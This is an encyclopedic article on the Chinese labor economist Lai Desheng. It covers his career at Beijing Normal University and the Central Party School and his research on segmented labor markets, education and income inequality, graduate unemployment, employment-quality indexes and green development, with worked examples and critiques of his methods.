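# Lai Desheng: career and work of a Chinese labor economist

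## Education, university posts and public roles

Lai Desheng (赖德胜, born 1965) is a Chinese labor economist. He trained at Beijing Normal University, ran its labor market research centre and later its business school, and is now a professor at the Central Party School, the Communist Party of China's school for senior officials. He published on the institutional division of the Chinese labor market in 1996, on unemployed graduates in 2001 and on the quality of jobs in 2011. Over the same years he moved closer to government, first doing particular research projects for ministries and then teaching at the Party School.

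Human capital means the knowledge, skills and health that make a person more productive, treated as the result of investment. In *从战略高度统筹促进青年就业*, an essay on youth employment, Lai (2023) uses the American economist Gary Becker's distinction between general and specific human capital. Command of a language is general because it helps in almost any job, while the ability to fly an aircraft is specific. Lai argues that young people entering work mostly have the general kind, while employers want the specific kind.

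Labor market segmentation is the division of a labor market into parts with different pay, security and rules, between which workers cannot move freely. The limit on movement matters most, because every economy has better and worse jobs, and a graduate who can move freely might sensibly take a worse one first and move up later. In the same essay, Lai argues that many Chinese graduates refuse to do this because the threshold between the two parts of the market is too high.

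One source of such barriers is hukou, China's household registration system, which ties access to many public services, and formerly many jobs, to a person's place of registration. In *中国における労働力市場に関する考察（2）*, a Japanese-language study of the Chinese labor market, Yang (2010) traces the split between town and country to administrative measures that the state applied from the founding of the People's Republic. In *增进劳动力市场发展的平衡性*, an article on balance in the labor market, Lai (2023) judges that reform has largely removed the open restrictions on movement, chiefly hukou, but that hidden ones remain. He wants cities to provide schooling, health care and social insurance according to how many people actually live there.

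### Training and early career

The fullest record of Lai's first 25 years in the profession is *LAI Desheng*, an English-language CV from Beijing Normal University with entries up to 2015. His native place is Anyuan, in the southern province of Jiangxi. He earned a bachelor's degree in economics at Beijing Normal University in 1988 and a master's there in 1991, and the university hired him as a teaching assistant the same year. He became a lecturer in 1993, an associate professor in 1996 and a full professor in 1999, when he was about 34.

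He studied for his doctorate from 1994 to 1997 at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main research body for the social sciences, and became an associate professor a year before receiving the degree. He had already settled on his subject by then. The National Social Science Foundation, which funds much of China's social science research, had supported his project on income gaps from 1993 to 1996, and by 1998 he had published articles on segmented labor markets and a book on education and income distribution.

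Beijing Normal University suited an economist who wanted to study schooling and wages together. "Normal" is an old term for teacher training, and the university has a tradition in the economics of education. In 2012, the business school's newsletter profiled Lai's colleague Wang Shanmai under a headline that ranked him first in the country in that field.

After his doctorate, Lai made three visits to universities abroad. He was at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in February 1998, the University of Gothenburg in Sweden from September 1999 to February 2000, and then the Autonomous University of Barcelona until August 2000. The Barcelona visit had the clearest influence on his work. It coincided with a project on labor market segmentation and integration in the European Union, supported by an EU-China programme for cooperation in higher education, and in 2001 he published a paper on the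 same subject in *The Journal of World Economy*. The comparison was relevant to his research on hukou because the EU was trying to integrate national labor markets that law and custom had kept separate. In 2001 he also published his first listed paper connecting segmentation with graduate unemployment in China. The dates are consistent with the European material having suggested the Chinese argument, but this is a guess.

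### Posts at Beijing Normal University

On his return, Lai went into administration, directing the university's Office of Social Sciences from 2001 to 2003. Such offices manage grant applications and research projects across departments, so the post would have taught him how national research funding works from the applicant's side. He was then president of Beijing Normal University Press from 2003 to 2007. The press had published his 1998 book, and in 2006 it published a volume on social security reform that he produced with Zhao Renwei and Wei Zhong. He later took his annual labor market reports to the same press.

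Also in 2003, Lai became director of the university's Center for Labor Market Research, the appointment that mattered most for his research. It allowed him to keep a group of co-authors together, gather data and publish work in series. Meng Dahu and Li Chang'an co-authored work with him repeatedly from the later 2000s onward. In 2012 the centre opened a survey base at a jewellery company of the China Gold Group, according to Beijing Normal University, which gave its researchers access to a working firm. The annual reports continued after the period covered by his CV, and Lai was still first author of the one for 2018, Lai, Li and colleagues' *2018中国劳动力市场发展报告* (online edition, 2025).

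In December 2008 he became dean of the business school, which also houses the university's economists, and he held the post for almost ten years. He continued to run large projects, including two funded by major grants from the National Social Science Foundation, one on a strategy to expand employment (2008 to 2011) and one on harmonious labor relations (2012 to 2015). He also taught development economics to undergraduates and labor economics to postgraduates.

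His contribution to the school is harder to judge. *The announcement of the appointment of the Dean* (2019), Beijing Normal University's account of the handover meeting, includes his own summary. By that summary, the school had become one of the university's largest by student numbers, and about 31% of its teachers had graduated from strong overseas universities. He also said that it had won EQUIS accreditation, a European quality mark for business schools, and that theoretical economics had received a national A grade. Zhou Zuoyu, a vice-president of the university, praised his sense of responsibility. Such remarks are usual at a farewell, and Chinese universities in general expanded and hired abroad during that decade, so the figures are better evidence of the school's condition when he left than of his own part in it.

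### The move to the Central Party School

Lai is no longer dean, though people who look him up in English may think he is, because his old CV lists a starting year for the deanship and no end. The standing committee of the university's Party committee decided on 11 October 2018 to remove him from the post. On 26 December it chose Qi Yudong, a specialist in industrial economics, to succeed him, and the university announced the change to staff on 9 January 2019. "Remove" is the standard wording in Chinese personnel notices and does not imply fault.

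Lai moved to the Central Party School at some point after the autumn of 2018 and most likely no later than 2022. None of his published biographies or papers dates the move, and the handover speeches don't mention where he was going. Lai and Wang (2024), in *“双碳”目标下绿色发展的就业效应*, a paper on green development and jobs, acknowledge a grant from the School with the number 2022YB016. If the first four digits are the year of award, as is usual, Lai was probably there by 2022. Both of his 2023 articles list the School as his employer, and one includes an e-mail address there. He was still on its staff in 2026, when he published *健全就业影响评估机制的逻辑与路径* (Lai, Wang and Peng, 2026), a paper on how officials should assess the effects of their decisions on jobs.

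The School is an unusual employer for an economist. It shares one organisation with the National Academy of Governance, which trains civil servants. According to the World Economic Forum's *Party School of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China*, its main task is to teach the Party's senior and middle-ranking officials, and it also serves as a think tank for the leadership. A professor there teaches people who run provinces, cities and ministries. At Beijing Normal University, Lai could reach such officials only through reports and commissions. The setting also shapes what he publishes. His 2023 article on labor market balance appeared in a forum of short essays intended to interpret the Party's 20th Congress. It is best read as an economist's argument for a policy line, and it contains little original data.

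His department at the School is called Social and Ecological Civilization, and his 2024 paper with Wang Yan closely fits that pairing of social policy with the environment. The two economists asked whether China's promise to cut carbon emissions will reduce employment. They scored 30 provinces on green development for each year from 2007 to 2021 and compared the scores with the number of people in work. After allowing for lasting differences between provinces and for national trends, they found that a 1% higher score was associated with about 0.13% higher employment. The link was clear in provinces where services dominate, but in industrial provinces they could not distinguish it from zero.

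The way the score was built weakens the result. Income per head, local government revenue, urban wages and rural incomes make up 54% of its weight, while carbon intensity makes up 1.5%. A province that only grew richer would score as greener, and richer provinces tend to add jobs anyway. The paper is better evidence that Lai continued to pursue his earlier questions at a new institution than of how a low-carbon policy affects employment.

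### Review panels, societies and honours

Lai has also held many part-time roles alongside these jobs. The most powerful within the profession are probably his places on the review committees of the National Social Science Foundation and the National Natural Science Foundation, which provide most competitive grants in Chinese economics. Reviewers help decide which research questions get funded, so Lai has helped set the standards of his field as well as meeting them as a grant recipient. The social science fund supported him repeatedly between 1993 and 2015, and the natural science fund paid for a project on urbanization and human capital from 2005 to 2008. This overlap is ordinary, since research councils in most countries draw their reviewers from the people they fund.

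He sat on the Ministry of Education's steering committee for university economics teaching. His posts in learned societies matched his research interests fairly closely. He was a vice-president of the Beijing society for human resources and social security and an executive member of the national associations for educational economics and for disability research; he had written a book on the education and employment of disabled people in 2008. He served on the editorial boards of several journals, including *Population & Economics* and *Studies in Labor Economics*, which later published his essay on labor market balance. By 2025 he was vice-president of the China Labor Economics Society.

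Of Lai's many awards, the title of Cheung Kong Scholar is the best indication of his standing. The Ministry of Education gave it to him in 2012 under its programme for distinguished professors. He also won a third prize in 2012 and a first prize in 2015 in the ministry's awards for research in the humanities and social sciences.

### Commissioned research and advice to government

Several public bodies have paid Lai for research. In 2009 he worked on a strategy for expanding employment for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning ministry, as officials were preparing the 12th Five-Year Plan, which was to start in 2011. In 2014 and 2015, before the 13th plan, the Ministry of Science and Technology paid him to study how innovation could lead people to start businesses and create jobs.

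International organisations asked Lai to study narrower problems. In 2013 the World Bank funded a project on how to ensure that migrant workers receive their wages. In 2015 the United Nations' International Labour Organization commissioned a study of rest periods in China. Lai and his colleagues had devoted their annual report to working time the year before.

Commissions of this sort are contracts in which the client chooses the topic and the researcher delivers a study. The client may use the study, shelve it or take one paragraph from it. The list in Lai's CV shows that planners and international agencies thought him worth hiring, but it is not evidence that any clause of a five-year plan came from him, and he does not claim this in the CV.

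Lai holds a formal, ongoing advisory position. Beijing Normal University's *BNUBS Held a Theoretical Lecture on "Structural Employment Contradictions among College Graduates"* (2025), a report of a talk he gave at his old business school, identifies him as a member of the expert database that serves the State Council's leading group on employment promotion and labor protection. The State Council is China's cabinet, and it uses leading groups to coordinate ministries. The database belongs to the group's office, which can consult Lai and the other specialists in it. Membership does not give him a seat in the group or a vote on its decisions, and how often officials have consulted him is not public.

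Qi Yudong, Lai's successor as dean, chaired the talk on 18 April 2025. The audience of more than 140 included trainees from the business school's Party school. The talk was about the mismatch between graduates and jobs, a subject on which Lai had first published 24 years earlier.

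## Segmented labor markets, education and income inequality

Lai's explanation of graduate unemployment depends on two earlier lines of work, one on the rules that keep workers out of jobs they could do and the other on how more schooling affects the distribution of income.

### Rules as barriers

In a market without barriers, pay gaps between equally skilled workers should not last. Workers leave the lower-paid job for the better-paid one, which pushes wages up in the first and holds them down in the second. Segmentation theory deals with cases in which something blocks this movement. Training can remove the obstacle if workers lack skills, but not if a rule excludes them. For example, a city office that hires only people with local hukou will turn away an accountant from the countryside however good she is.

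"The Institutional Segmentation of Labor Market" (1996) was Lai's study of rules of this sort. He also published a review of segmentation theory that year, when the theory was still contested. Dickens and Lang (1992) had re-examined the evidence for it in *Labor Market Segmentation Theory*, and Xiao (2006), in *劳动力市场分割理论综述及缔约视角的思考*, found that economists still disagreed about the causes and forms of segmentation. The emphasis on institutions suited China, where the state itself had created many of the divisions. Lai also studied obstacles other than rules. His 2006 paper with Meng Dahu on northeast China, an old centre of state heavy industry, dealt with specific human capital, which can keep workers from moving even when the rules allow it.

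Segmentation also changes what the return to schooling, the percentage by which an extra year of education raises earnings, measures. In a divided market, it reflects both what a person has learned and whether their diploma gets them into the better-paid part. Two people with the same degree can therefore get quite different returns.

Chinese survey data fit this reasoning fairly well. Li Chunling's *文化水平如何影响人们的经济收入* used a survey of 73 districts and counties in 12 provinces to examine how institutions and the division into sectors affect how education influences income. She interpreted the change in returns to education as a sign that pay was moving from egalitarian to competitive rules. Liu Jingming's *劳动力市场结构变迁与人力资本收益*, which compared national surveys from 1996 and 2003, was more cautious. He found that returns had not risen most where markets had advanced furthest, as they should have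 if market competition alone set them. State regulation and arrangements left over from the planned economy still affected returns, alongside reward for performance. A rising average return is therefore weak evidence that barriers have come down.

Lai's 2001 paper "Segmentation of Labor Market in the EU Integration Process", which followed his visit to Barcelona, examined segmentation in a region where citizens already had a legal right to work in other member states. Even with that right, language, professional licences and pension rules can keep people in their home countries. In China, too, obstacles have remained after open bans ended. Zhang and Yuan (2024), in *中国城市劳动力市场的双重二元分割*, studied residents of China's largest cities using data from 2019. They used a statistical procedure to group workers by the features of their jobs, then tabulated moves between the groups. Workers tended to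 stay in the same group, and some barriers blocked movement in only one direction.

### Why more schooling can first widen inequality

In "Education Expansion and Income Inequality" (1997), Lai compared 49 countries and found that income inequality follows an inverted U, higher at middling levels of education than at low or high ones. Later Chinese studies cite the paper for this result, including *教育扩展背景下我国城镇教育收益率的变动趋势研究*, which examines returns to schooling in Chinese cities from 2002 to 2018. In 1998, Lai published the article "Education, Labor market and Income Distribution" and the book *Education and Income Distribution* in the same month.

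The inverted U arises partly from arithmetic. If a share p of people are graduates, and each graduate counts as 1 and everyone else as 0, the variance of schooling, a standard measure of spread, is p(1−p). The variance is small when either few people or nearly all people have degrees, because most people then have the same schooling, and it is largest when half do.

The table also includes two Gini coefficients, which range from 0 when everyone has the same amount to nearly 1 when one person has everything. All the numbers are illustrative, and the income column assumes that a graduate earns exactly twice as much as a non-graduate.

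| Share who are graduates | Spread of schooling, p(1−p) | Gini of income | Gini of schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In the example, income inequality rises and then falls, as in Lai's result, while the Gini of schooling falls throughout. Liu Jingming (2023), in *教育扩张与分布型教育不平等*, proved that the education Gini inherently tends to fall as schooling expands, and confirmed this with international data. Akita (2024), in *Educational Expansion and Educational Inequality*, worked through hypothetical cases and found that the inverted U appears with some measures but not others. Researchers who use different measures can therefore disagree about whether the same expansion made schooling more or less equal.

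The example also holds the graduate pay premium fixed, but in real expansions it changes. According to Wei (2016), in *教育扩展、分布与质量对收入分配差距的影响研究*, the changing mix of graduates and others first widens the income gap, and then the growing supply of graduates lowers the premium. If the premium shrinks, inequality starts to fall sooner. If demand for graduates grows faster than supply and the premium rises, inequality may not fall at all. For example, if the graduate share rises from 50% to 70% while the premium grows by a fifth, the variance of schooling falls from 0.25 to 0.21, but the variance of income rises by about 21% because it depends on the square of the premium.

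The arithmetic produces a curve of the same shape as the one Lai found. Ram (1990), in *Educational Expansion and Schooling Inequality*, had already found a similar curve for inequality in schooling itself across about 100 countries, with a peak at an average of about seven years of school. But a comparison of 49 countries is weak evidence of how inequality will change in any one of them. Countries with more schooling may also have stronger unions or higher taxes, which would lower inequality regardless of schooling. The simple formula's peak at 50% also doesn't show when China would reach its turning point. Even when graduates earn double what others earn, the Gini of income peaks at a graduate share of about 41%.

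Chinese data support the rising side of the curve better than the falling side. Sun (2005) found an inverted U and split the effect of expansion into two parts, the distribution of schooling and the private return to it. Wei also found an inverted U in data on 24 provinces from 1995 to 2011, and concluded that China was still to the left of the peak. This is plausible despite the rapid growth in college enrolment, because most of the workforce had left school before that growth began.

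Richer countries should show the decline in inequality that Lai's 1997 curve predicts, but the evidence is mixed. Coady and Dizioli (2017) found in *Income Inequality and Education Revisited* that unequal schooling is strongly associated with unequal incomes, even after allowing for how slowly inequality changes and for influence in both directions. This supports the view that spreading education evenly helps. However, Makhlouf and Lalley (2023) followed 20 wealthy countries from 1870 to 2016 in *Education Expansion, Income Inequality and Structural Transformation* and found that expansion raised income inequality in the long run. Du and Guo (2023) add in *教育与收入分配* that mass education in the West did not close income gaps over a century, and that in China returns to education rose while labor's share of national income fell. Lai's curve holds up as a description of how expansion can work,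 but not as a forecast that inequality will fall by itself.

### Who gets the extra places

If expanding education does not automatically narrow gaps, its effect depends largely on which children benefit. "How to Use Education Reduce Income Inequality" (2015), which Lai wrote with Yang Juan and Qiu Muyuan, addresses this issue. Chen, Kang and Hou (2023), in *公共服务均等化、教育公平与共同富裕*, cite it for the point that unequal educational opportunity widens income gaps.

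Yang and Qiu, two of its three authors, published a closely related model in English the next year. *The impact of education on income inequality and intergenerational mobility* (2016) follows families across generations and separates compulsory schooling (grades 1 to 9) from high school and university. In the model, children of the richest families start out 1.36 times as able as children of the poorest, and the gap in human capital later grows to 2.35 times. Family spending on early education is an important cause. These results depend on how the model represents ability, but the timing matters for policy because a government that pays only for more university places acts after much of the gap has opened.

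In a 2018 lecture, *教育是否可以缓解收入不平等*, which Peking University's School of Economics summarised, Yang explained why it is hard to establish how much parents' education itself affects their children's. Researchers compare twins to hold genes and upbringing constant, but they often can't tell identical twins from fraternal ones, and they attribute every remaining difference to schooling. Adopted children don't share their adoptive parents' genes, but better-off adopters may choose particular children.

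Chen, Kang and Hou drew stronger evidence from changes in administrative borders. When a Chinese county becomes an urban district, its residents gain access to city schools they could not attend before. After such conversions, the chance of entering high school rose by 4.10% and of entering university by 4.88%, and people completed 0.29 more years of schooling. Their long-run incomes rose by 8.67%, and inequality within the area fell. The finding connects Lai's first two subjects, because in this case removing an institutional barrier both raised schooling and narrowed income gaps. Conversion also changes public services and local economies in other ways, so access to city schools may not explain all of these gains.

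Zhao (2023), in *教育机会不平等的变化趋势及成因*, measured how much of the inequality in Chinese schooling came from circumstances that children cannot choose. Between 2002 and 2018, the part due to hukou shrank and the part due to the father's schooling grew. Family background mattered most for entry to leading universities. Sociologists call one version of this pattern "maximally maintained inequality", in which new places go first to advantaged families and the gap at that level of schooling closes only after nearly all their children are enrolled.

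Using data on 32 countries, Bu, Chen and Ma (2022) found in *公共教育投入与收入差距* that public spending on education narrowed income gaps in the long run, but the effect was clear only in upper-middle-income countries. Where few people attended university and the state paid little of the cost, more spending widened the gap in the short run. Drawing on the international literature, Bennett (2024) similarly concludes in *Education and inequality* that the effect of expanding education depends on how it is expanded and who can get in.

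### Why graduates wait for work

Graduate unemployment could hardly exist in China while the state assigned every graduate to a job. Jiang (2015), in *中国における高学歴化と大卒者就職に関する研究*, dates this system from 1949 to 1984. Graduates and employers then chose each other until 1993, when graduates began finding their own work. Economists then had to explain educated unemployment, in which people with higher education are out of work even while other jobs are vacant.

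Lai linked graduate unemployment to labor market segmentation in "Labor market Segmentation and Graduates Unemployment" (2001). A national research grant supported work on the subject from 2002 to 2006, and in 2005 he and Tian Yongpo published "An Explanation on the Formation of Chinese 'Educated Unemployment'". He returned to the argument in his 2023 essay on youth employment.

A graduate may have good reason to refuse a lesser job if her first job fixes her labor-market segment. In a hypothetical example, she looks ten years ahead and has an offer of a lesser job paying 5 a year, or 50 in total. If she instead spends a year unemployed and searching, she has a 60% chance of then getting a job paying 8 a year, and otherwise takes the lesser one. Over the remaining nine years she would earn 72 in the better job or 45 in the lesser one, which averages 61.2 at those odds. She therefore does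 better on average to wait, provided she can afford it.

If she can move freely, she takes the lesser job, earns 5 in the first year while she searches, and has the same 60% chance of moving up. Her average becomes 66.2, so she gains nothing by spending the year unemployed. Pay differences therefore lead her to wait only when there is a barrier to moving up from the lesser job. The barrier need not be absolute. In this example, she will wait if taking the lesser job would cut her chance of moving up from 60% to below about 41%. Lang and Dickens had discussed the general connection between divided markets and unemployment a decade earlier, in *Labor Market Segmentation, Wage Dispersion and Unemployment* (1992).

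The argument applies to China only if some jobs were better paid, hard to get at first and hard to move into later. Li, Zhang and Zhao, in *中国城镇就业所有制结构的演变*, studied urban households from 1988 to 2000 and separated the wish to work for the state from the ability to get a state job. State pay stayed above pay elsewhere, and people's preference for state jobs remained fairly strong, although it weakened in the 1990s. Limits on entry loosened, though they tightened somewhat during the mass layoffs of the mid-1990s. Ning (2010), in *Can Educational Expansion Improve Income Inequality?*, found in surveys from 1997 and 2006 that educated people tended to enter the state sector and seldom changed jobs. These results support the premises but do not show that unemployed graduates were waiting for state jobs.

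### University expansion and skill mismatch

Rapid university expansion is the obvious competing explanation. Tang and Zhang (2006) report that enrolment grew by an average of 4.76% a year from 1994 to 1998 and 22.88% a year from 1999 to 2004. They argue that a degree became a weaker signal of ability as more people held one, which pushed able students towards postgraduate study and extra certificates. The share of the age group in higher education rose from 9.8% in 1998 to 54.4% in 2020, according to *Higher Education Expansion in China, 1999–2003*.

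The timing gives Lai some support. Students who began four-year degrees in 1999 graduated in 2003, two years after his first paper on the subject, so university expansion cannot have created the problem he described, though it could have made the problem much worse. Tan (2011) goes further, arguing in *制度性失业与中国大学生就业难* that expansion changed only the form of graduate unemployment. In his account, unequal resources between regions lead young people to attend university as a way of moving to a city, which increases the supply of graduates.

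The best evidence on university expansion goes against such a strong claim. Xing and Li (2011), in *扩招“大跃进”、教育机会与大学毕业生就业*, used large samples from 2000 and 2005 to compare people who reached the entrance examination before and after the expansion, subtracting the change in a comparison group to remove general trends. Expansion raised graduates' unemployment rate by about 9 percentage points. Roughly half of the increase came from a fall in graduates' average ability, as universities admitted students they would once have rejected, and barriers between segments can't explain that half.

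Other economists put more weight on a mismatch between graduates' skills and the vacancies. Jin Juan (2006), in *我国知识失业的成因与对策分析*, blames both an excess of graduates and a poor fit between what they studied and what employers need. Mo Rong, of the Chinese labor ministry's research institute, also blames both total numbers and poor matching in *産業構造調整の大卒就職への影響と対策*, and points to low retention and satisfaction among graduates who do find work.

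All of these explanations predict unemployed graduates, so unemployment totals cannot distinguish between them, but records of job offers could. Under Lai's account, graduates turn down work they are able to do, and those from the same course behave differently depending on whether a lesser first job would trap them. If mismatch alone is the cause, employers turn the graduates down, and unemployment varies mainly by field of study. If the number of graduates is the main cause, unemployment should jump for the cohorts that expansion enlarged, as Xing and Li found. A general shortage of demand could add to unemployment under any of these explanations, and Zhu gives it a large role in China's current employment difficulties in *China’s unemployment rate is 5%*.

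The explanations can also work together. In the invented example, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a good job is above about 19%. If expansion cuts that chance from 60% to 30%, graduates will still be willing to wait, but far more of them will fail to get a good job. The best reading of the Chinese evidence is probably that expansion caused most of the rise after 2003 and that segmentation helps explain why vacancies elsewhere did not absorb it.

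Waiting also costs money, and a rural family is less able to afford a year of it than a family in Beijing. Lai examined such differences in later papers. In 2011 he wrote with Meng and Tian about the employment gap between graduates from cities and the countryside. In 2012 he, Meng and Su Lifeng asked whether social connections replace human capital in a graduate's job search or add to it.

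## Measuring job quality and judging employment policy

Lai began trying to measure the quality of China's jobs in 2011, when his team at Beijing Normal University published the first *China Labor Market Development Report*. Each annual volume had a theme. The first was employment quality, measured by factors such as pay, security, hours, protection and labor relations. Later volumes covered university expansion, disabled workers, working time and entrepreneurship. The 2018 volume, which Lai wrote with Li Chang'an, Meng Dahu and Wang Qi, was about labor market balance.

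The team wrote for officials as well as economists. In the 2018 volume, Lai, Li and colleagues start from the 19th Party Congress's statement that China's development was "unbalanced and insufficient" and end with policy aims.

### The employment quality index

Lai's 2011 framework was meant to measure the quality of employment across a whole region. An unemployment rate leaves this out, since an engineer with a pension and a day laborer without a contract both count as employed. Under the framework, employment is good when job opportunities keep growing, the economy makes full use of its workers, work improves family life and people's abilities, people who lose a job can find another, and the law protects workers' rights. Lai turned these conditions into six groups of indicators, covering the employment environment, employability, the employment situation, pay, social protection and labor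 relations. He applied the approach to China's provinces with Su Lifeng, Meng and Li in an article published the same year.

In November 2011 the team reported that employment quality was low overall and highest in the province-level cities of Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, according to Xinhua's *Poor employment quality affects growth quality* (2011). Lai told the news agency that poor jobs were a major reason for the poor quality of China's growth. A regional ranking can't establish that, because rich cities can afford better wages and insurance, so good growth may produce good jobs at least as much as the reverse.

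The ranking also depends on the weight given to each indicator. Suppose province A scores 90 for pay and 40 for security, while province B scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, B leads by 70 to 65. If pay carries 70% of the weight, A leads by 75 to 66, even though the jobs in both provinces are the same as before. A moves ahead of B once the weight on pay passes about 57%.

Many Chinese economists use the entropy method, which derives the weights from the data. For each indicator, the analyst calculates each province's share p of the national total, then computes e = −(1/ln n) Σ p ln p, where n is the number of provinces. If all the shares are equal, e is 1, and if one province has the entire total, e is 0. The weight is proportional to 1 − e, so an indicator gets more weight the more unevenly its total is spread across provinces.

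This method is less neutral than it looks, because the weights depend on how the analyst scales the data. If pay in three provinces is 1, 2 and 3, and insurance covers 50%, 50% and 60% of workers, pay gets 96% of the weight. If the analyst first rescales both indicators to run from 0 to 1, as is common, pay gets only 30%. Neither weight reflects how much workers value pay or insurance.

In *我国就业质量评价研究*, Zhang Kangsi and Li Shanle (2015) used the entropy method to measure employment quality in the northeastern province of Liaoning. They found that pay, employability and labor relations had the largest influence. The province's score fell sharply in 2007 and peaked in 2012. The entropy method gives more weight to indicators that vary more, so the large influence of those three groups partly reflects how much their indicators varied over the years.

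Other economists have since built provincial indexes with different indicators and methods. Qi Yudong, who succeeded Lai as dean, measured employment quality from 2008 to 2018 with Liu and Ding. Their paper, *数字经济发展、就业结构优化与就业质量提升*, reports that average scores were low but rising, and that the centre and west were still behind the east. *Research on the Evaluation and Influencing Factors of China's Provincial Employment Quality* (2024) also uses six dimensions, but relies on principal tensor analysis, a technique for summarising data that vary by place, time and indicator. He Jiaxin and Li Haiyang (2026) built another index for 29 provinces in *中国就业质量的区域差异、动态演进及影响因素*. The low average and eastern lead in Qi's study match Lai's 2011 results, so the broad pattern is fairly reliable. Exact provincial ranks are less so, and officials would be unwise to reward or punish anyone for moving up or down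 a few places.

### Evaluating a decade of employment policy

Also in 2011, Lai and his colleagues published an evaluation of China's employment policy from 1998 to 2008. The decade began with mass layoffs at state firms. The government responded with an "active employment policy" that included retraining, small loans, and tax relief for firms that hired laid-off workers. Two major laws, one on employment promotion and one on labor contracts, took effect in 2008.

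Any assessment of these policies has to account for other changes at the time. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its export factories then hired huge numbers of workers, so employment would have grown even if the government had retrained nobody. Comparing participants in a programme with non-participants only partly solves this problem, because those who sign up for retraining may be keener to work, and local officials may choose the applicants who are easiest to place. The most convincing evidence would come from programmes that reached similar cities at different dates, but a national policy introduced everywhere at about the same time offers few such comparisons.

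### From segmentation to balance

By 2018 Lai's team had moved from measuring job quality to measuring the condition of the labor market as a whole. Its labor market balance index combined nine lower-level indices under four headings. Caixin Global's *China's Labor Market Has Grown More Balanced, Report Says* (2019) lists these as supply and demand, income and inequality, mobility, and social insurance coverage. The national score rose from 53.6 in 2007 to 64.7 in 2016.

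The team credited government policy with much of the rise, citing lower barriers to movement, better protection for migrant workers, redistribution and vocational training. But they also wrote that labor mobility was gradually declining and that hukou was still an obvious barrier. Both accounts may be true, since rules can loosen while fewer people move for other reasons, but together they leave unclear how much of the improvement came from freer movement.

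They also concluded that the market recovers from a shock within a year or two. The score dipped in 2008, during the global financial crisis, and then resumed its rise. One crisis in ten years is weak evidence for a general rule, especially since the government spent heavily to end it. The team itself attributed large swings in the supply and demand component to government action, including excessive control during crises.

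Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong scored well, while Qinghai, Sichuan, Yunnan and Guizhou scored poorly. Henan, a populous inland province, lost ground as its industries changed, Caixin Global reports. The national score can rise even as such gaps widen. If an eastern province goes from 60 to 75 and a western one from 45 to 55, their average rises by 12.5 points, but the gap between them grows from 15 points to 20. Something similar may have happened in China. *劳动力市场高质量发展的测度及时空特征* (2024), a study of labor market development from 2010 to 2019, found improvement everywhere except the northeast, but also growing differences between regions, mainly between the east and the rest of the country.

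Lai changed what he meant by "balance" in his 2023 essay on labor market balance, published in the fifth issue of that year's *Studies in Labor Economics*. He notes that existing work, including his own team's, measures balance by supply and demand, price, mobility and government intervention, and that by these measures it has been rising. He then turns to how evenly different parts of the labor market develop. This makes reducing segmentation a policy aim, with the government narrowing the differences between the parts and making it easier to move between them.

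He describes three such divides. The first is regional. In 2022, average pay at larger enterprises was above 100,000 yuan in the east, compared with 73,000 in the centre, 82,000 in the west and 81,000 in the northeast. The second is between town and country. He points out that agriculture employs 24% of workers but produces only 7% of GDP, so output per worker is about four times as high in the rest of the economy. The third is within cities, where informal workers mostly lack the contracts, insurance and some prospect of promotion that formal workers have.

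Lai argues that these divides also harm people on the better side of them. He distinguishes a competitive sector, which contributes more directly to innovation, from a non-competitive sector, which offers higher returns. He says graduates in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine crowd into the non-competitive sector, so part of what was spent on training them is wasted. Young people also base their wage expectations on the few secure, well-paid jobs, so some regions and industries have too many applicants while others can't recruit. Lai gives this as one reason unemployment among urban 16- to 24-year-olds passed 20% at one point in 2023.

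Lai observes that market forces already work more fully in the informal sector, where pay and protection are worse, so he doesn't conclude that China simply needs freer markets. He considers informal work flexible but too unstable, and wants wider unemployment and injury insurance to correct this. He also proposes easier movement, support for small firms, and more public spending on the education of rural and informal workers.

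These measures would mostly improve the weaker parts of the labor market. None of them directly reduces the rewards of the non-competitive sector, even though Lai argues that graduates crowd into it because of those rewards. If pay and security there keep rising too, the poorer sector could improve for years without becoming relatively more attractive. The omission may be political, since state employers make up much of China's non-competitive sector, but Lai does not discuss it.

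### Proposals on youth employment

In his youth employment essay, also from 2023, Lai proposes better skills, more jobs and better matching between the two. He starts with skills because he thinks the main problem is the kind of worker employers want, more than the total number of jobs. New entrants to the workforce average about 14 years of schooling, but fewer than half of graduates studied science, engineering, agriculture or medicine. He wants universities to train more people in these fields and the government to support job-specific training in schools, firms and independent centres.

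Lai's example of a specific skill, flying an aircraft, fits Becker's distinction only loosely. Becker called training specific when it raises a worker's output mainly at the firm that provides it, and a pilot can leave for another airline. The difference affects who should pay for training, because a firm that teaches skills its rivals also need may lose the workers before it recovers the cost, so it will tend to train too few. This is a stronger argument for the public support Lai calls for than the one he gives.

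In his essay on balance, however, Lai says that engineers too queue for sheltered jobs. If so, having more of them will not help much. His proposal for "labor education", meant to give students a more positive attitude to work, has a similar weakness. He worries about young people who "lie flat", a Chinese phrase for opting out of competition, and argues that those with reasonable wage expectations search harder and find work sooner. But he has also argued since 2001 that a lesser first job traps graduates. If it does, refusing one may be sensible, and changing students' attitudes would not make such jobs easier to leave.

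Most of the additional jobs would have to come from private firms, which by Lai's figures provide more than 80% of urban employment and over 90% of new urban jobs. He also expects growth in services. The population is ageing fast, but elderly care has fewer than 2 million workers, and fewer than 20,000 of them hold a certificate. Care work tends to pay badly, and it will attract few graduates unless pay improves.

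Lai also notes that young people struggle to find suitable jobs because recruitment websites list too many vacancies to sort through easily and some employers never advertise openly. He recommends individual advice, local job centres and public employment services that reach the countryside. He also wants education authorities to give more weight to graduate employment when they approve degree programmes and assess departments. This could push universities to drop courses that don't lead to jobs, but it could also tempt them to count any short contract as a success. Lai's quality index was meant to address this weakness of simple job counts.

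### Green development and employment

In their 2024 study linking provinces' green scores to employment, Lai and Wang Yan went back to measuring the number of workers in each province, although their grant was for research on "fuller and higher-quality employment". This measure would show no change if a province replaced secure factory jobs with the same number of insecure ones.

Lai and Wang use a two-way fixed effects model, which in simplified form is:

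log employment = α × log green score + controls + province effect + year effect

The province effect removes whatever stays constant in a province, such as its location, and the year effect removes whatever hits all provinces equally, such as a national recession. The regression therefore tests whether employment rose more than usual in provinces whose green score rose more than usual. It also controls for urbanization, foreign investment, student numbers and government spending. The estimate of α is 0.134, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.25, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to nearly twice the estimate.

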